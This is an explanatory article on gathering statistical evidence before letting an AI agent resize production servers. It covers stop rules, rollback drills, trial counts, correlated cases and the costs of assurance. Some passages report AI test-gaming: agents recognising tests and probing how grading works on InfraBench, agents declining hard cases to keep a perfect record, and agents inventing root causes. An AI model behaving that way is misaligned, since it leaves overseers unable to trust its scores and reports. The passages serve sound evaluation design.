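Each stage needs its own claim. Good results on test servers show that the agent can carry out a resize, but they show little about whether it chooses the right size for production, because test servers have no customers and no Friday evening peak.

**Stop conditions.** Bilal and colleagues recommend stop rules that software can enforce, triggered by conditions such as missing evidence, contradictory observations or a failed check. The shop's software could refuse a resize if memory data is missing for any day in the last month, or if two tools report different loads. It could halt all resizing if response times rise by 10% or if the agent suddenly proposes five times its usual number of changes. Levy and colleagues added a similar alarm to Narya because outdated rules sometimes flagged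 many hosts in a short time.

Once the agent has used up its error budget, it goes back to giving advice. The budget also serves as a test of the claim that fewer than 1 in 126 production resizes are harmful. If the claim is true, the chance of two or more harmful resizes among 40 is at most 4%, so after a second one the shop should doubt the claim rather than blame bad luck.

To check the savings, the shop picks 20 of the 40 production servers at random, resizes them and leaves the rest unchanged for a month. Suppose each group cost $5,000 the month before. The resized group now costs $4,700, and the unchanged group costs $5,400 because a busy month brought more data traffic. A before-and-after comparison would show a saving of only $300. Compared with the unchanged group, the saving is $700, or $35 per server, while the agent had forecast $40. With only 20 servers in each group, part of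 the difference between the groups may be chance.

Two details from Narya's experiments would make this check fairer. Levy and colleagues start counting interruptions when Narya selects a plan, not when it carries it out, so that a slow plan doesn't look better than it is. They also count interruptions on the hosts that receive the moved virtual machines. The shop should count resizes that failed or came late, and any load that a smaller server pushed onto its neighbours.

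**The rollback drill.** An engineer shrinks a server, sends it recorded traffic from Friday evening and times the return to the old size. By the same bound that applied to IBM's ten runs, ten successful drills in a row support a success rate of only 74%, and it takes 59 to support 95%. Software can repeat the drill on test servers overnight. Some drills should include a complication, such as a cloud region that has run out of the larger size.

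### How many trials are enough

The rarer an organization needs mistakes to be, the more trials it needs. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, it needs N trials without a failure, where N is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Error rate to rule out | Where it comes from | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 19.4% | Break-even if a bad resize costs $2,000 | 14 |
| 5%, or 1 in 20 | The claim for test servers | 59 |
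| 0.79%, or 1 in 126 | Break-even if a bad resize costs $60,000 | 376 |
| 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | A stricter target | 2,995 |

The two break-even rates come from the earlier example, where each resize saves $480. A bad resize might cost $60,000 if the checkout page stays down all Friday evening. A rollback that reliably works can therefore reduce the number of trials the shop needs from 376 to 14. Most companies would want an error rate well below break-even, though.

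A good agent can also fail such a test. One that makes a mistake in 1 of 1,000 resizes has a 31% chance of making at least one mistake in 376. The shop could decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but would then need 596 trials. It shouldn't continue after a failure until the failure rate looks better. Bilal and colleagues recommend that evaluators report both the number of harmful events and the number of opportunities for them, so "0 of 376" rather than "0%", and never present a clean record as zero risk.

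All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent, and cases from one company rarely are. Suppose the 376 cases come from 47 groups of eight servers, and the servers in each group run the same software under the same load. If the agent is either right or wrong about a whole group, the company has only 47 independent trials, which rule out only error rates above 6.2%, or about 1 in 16. Similarly, 2,995 cases in groups of five would count as 599 trials and support a claim of 1 in 200, not 1 in 1,000.

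The cases in a group are usually only partly alike. A standard rough correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the results within a group agree. With groups of eight and a ρ of 0.2, the 376 cases count as about 157, which is enough to rule out error rates above 1.9%.

More servers don't help if every trial misses the same condition, such as the month-end accounts. The trials have to differ in ways that could cause a failure, such as the time of the month, type of program and age of the data.

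Microsoft faced this problem in Narya's experiments because the same host is often flagged several times for the same underlying defect. Narya therefore gives a host the same plan each time within an experiment, so that one faulty host doesn't count as evidence for two competing plans.

The web shop can't collect 376 independent trials from 40 servers. It could replay twelve months for each server, but the months of a single server resemble each other, and a replay doesn't show how a resize affects a live service. Its realistic options are to make mistakes less harmful or to keep requiring an engineer's approval for changes in production.

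### When good results mislead

Even with enough independent trials, a test can measure the wrong thing. Researchers usually inject one clear fault at a time, while real incidents may develop slowly, overlap or begin at an outside supplier. Zhao and colleagues list this difference as one of four recurring threats to the validity of evaluations. Tests of cost agents can have the same problem. A server deliberately left idle for a test is much easier to judge than one that is idle because a product launch slipped by three weeks.

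Production records are realistic, but they contain mainly the problems that somebody noticed and wrote down. For example, a company that replays its past resizes will find the ones engineers considered worth making, but not the difficult cases they left alone.

A benchmark is *contaminated* if its tasks or answers were in the model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. A company can reduce this risk by testing on its own recent bills, which no model was trained on. Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents, which also shows whether they keep up with changes in its systems.

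An agent may also recognise a test without having seen its tasks. Server names such as "fault-demo-3", round prices and a fault that starts exactly on the hour can all reveal it. An agent that has learned how a benchmark injects faults can then guess the usual cause. This concern is plausible because most of the commands flagged as dangerous on InfraBench were attempts to find out how the grading worked. Shadow mode is harder to recognise because the agent uses the same data and tools as it would in real use.

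Scoring methods can also be flawed. For years, many researchers scored anomaly detectors with point adjustment, which gives a detector credit for an entire anomaly if it raises an alert at any point during it. A cost detector that first flagged a 30-day overspend on day 29 would get full credit. Zhao and colleagues list point adjustment among the practices that made weak detectors look competitive.

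Stricter grading can lower a score substantially. In OpenRCA 2.0, 76% of runs named a correct service, but only 20.7% found the complete set of root causes. On ORCA-bench, a set of more than 1,000 on-call tasks, agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases, according to the same survey.

Many companies use a second language model to grade an agent's explanations because it can read thousands of them, but it may score a fluent explanation higher than a correct one. Google uses such a grader for an agent's reasoning but checks the final repair with fixed rules. Under these rules, a proposal to "roll back" gets no credit unless it specifies the exact program and version.

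Human graders aren't independent if they see the machine's answer first. At Google, software suggests what fixed an incident, and the on-call engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This produces verified cases with little effort, but based on experiments on automation bias, engineers probably accept some wrong suggestions. An agent that has learned the same wrong answers will look more accurate than it is. Google could measure how much this affects the labels by asking a few engineers to label a sample without seeing the suggestions.

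An agent can also improve its score by declining difficult cases. Suppose it resizes 30 servers without a mistake and passes the other 110 to an engineer. Its record is perfect, but it has done only about a fifth of the work. Evaluators should report the number of cases the agent could have handled alongside the number it did handle.

### What requires a new test

Assurance applies to a particular version of an agent in a particular setting. Zhao and colleagues argue that a company should treat any increase in the agent's authority as reversible, and withdraw it when the evidence, the tools or the conditions of use change materially.

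| What changes | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Any of its judgements, and the pattern of its errors | Replay, shadow mode and a new canary |
| The prompt or an instruction file | How it treats exceptions, such as emergency servers | Replay, including every case it once got wrong |
| A tool or data format | That it receives complete and correct data | Checks of the data, then sandbox tests |
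| Its permissions | The limit on the damage it can do | The whole case, for the added authority |
| The price list or a discount | The savings, and the acceptable error rate | The calculation, and more trials if the new rate is stricter |
| The workload | That past usage predicts future usage | Shadow mode over a full accounting cycle |

A new model needs the most testing, even if it is better on average, because it may fail on cases that the older model handled. Vendors can also change a model or the software around it without changing the model's name, so the shop should record the exact version and run a small set of known cases every night.

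Changes to data can be hard to notice. At Microsoft, another team changed the format of some important operating-system signals, and Narya no longer read them correctly. The monitoring software caught the problem, and engineers had to patch Narya. If a billing export switched from dollars to cents, or a memory metric switched from used to free, a cost agent might misinterpret the numbers and keep producing recommendations that look normal.

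A change in prices can make the existing evidence inadequate, even though it doesn't affect whether a server is large enough. If the provider cuts all prices by a quarter, each resize saves $360 a year instead of $480. A $60,000 mistake then has to happen in fewer than about 1 in 168 resizes, so the company needs 501 trials without a failure instead of 376.

For smaller changes, the company can start with a replay and run further tests only if the agent's answers change. Zhao and colleagues recommend adding every resolved incident to the test set. They would also return an agent to shadow mode if it attempts more unsupported actions or if telemetry coverage falls.

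### Does assurance cost more than the agent saves?

For the web shop, gathering this evidence would cost more in the first year than the agent's production resizes save. If building the replay and the sandbox takes 120 hours, drills and routine retests take 80 hours a year, and checking each of 376 cases takes half an hour, the first-year cost at $100 an hour is $38,800. The 40 production resizes save $19,200 a year. An engineer could check all 40 by hand for $2,000, so the shop has no financial reason to let the agent change production servers alone.

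By contrast, an agent that shrinks test servers after each load test and restores them before the next might make 1,000 changes a year. If an engineer spent ten minutes approving each one, that would cost about $16,700 a year. Supervising the first 59 for ten minutes each would cost about $1,000, and the sandbox tests and drills for these servers are simple.

For a company that makes 500 production resizes a year, savings of $240,000 cover the $38,800 first-year cost of assurance. The company could instead have engineers approve each change the agent recommends, which costs $25,000 a year. Over two years, approval costs $50,000. Assurance costs $46,800, because the second year requires only the $8,000 for drills and retests. If the company has to check another 376 cases in the second year because of a new model, assurance costs $65,600 and approval is cheaper.

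The company can avoid some of this expense if its engineers already approve every change. Each approved change also serves as a trial, provided that someone records the proposal, the decision and how the server performed over the next accounting cycle. The company can then collect its 376 cases without extra reviews before deciding whether to ask for more authority for the agent.

Reducing the damage from a mistake has a larger effect. If tested rollbacks limit the average loss to $2,000, the company might accept an error rate of 1 in 20. At that rate, 500 resizes still save a net $178,000, and the company needs 59 trials instead of 376. Assurance then costs $30,950 over two years, and repeating the trials for a new model adds only $2,950.

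The objection is weakest when the agent would otherwise act without any evidence. In the earlier example, where 2% of changes were bad and each bad one cost $60,000, the company lost $364,800 on 500 changes, more than nine times the first-year cost of assurance.
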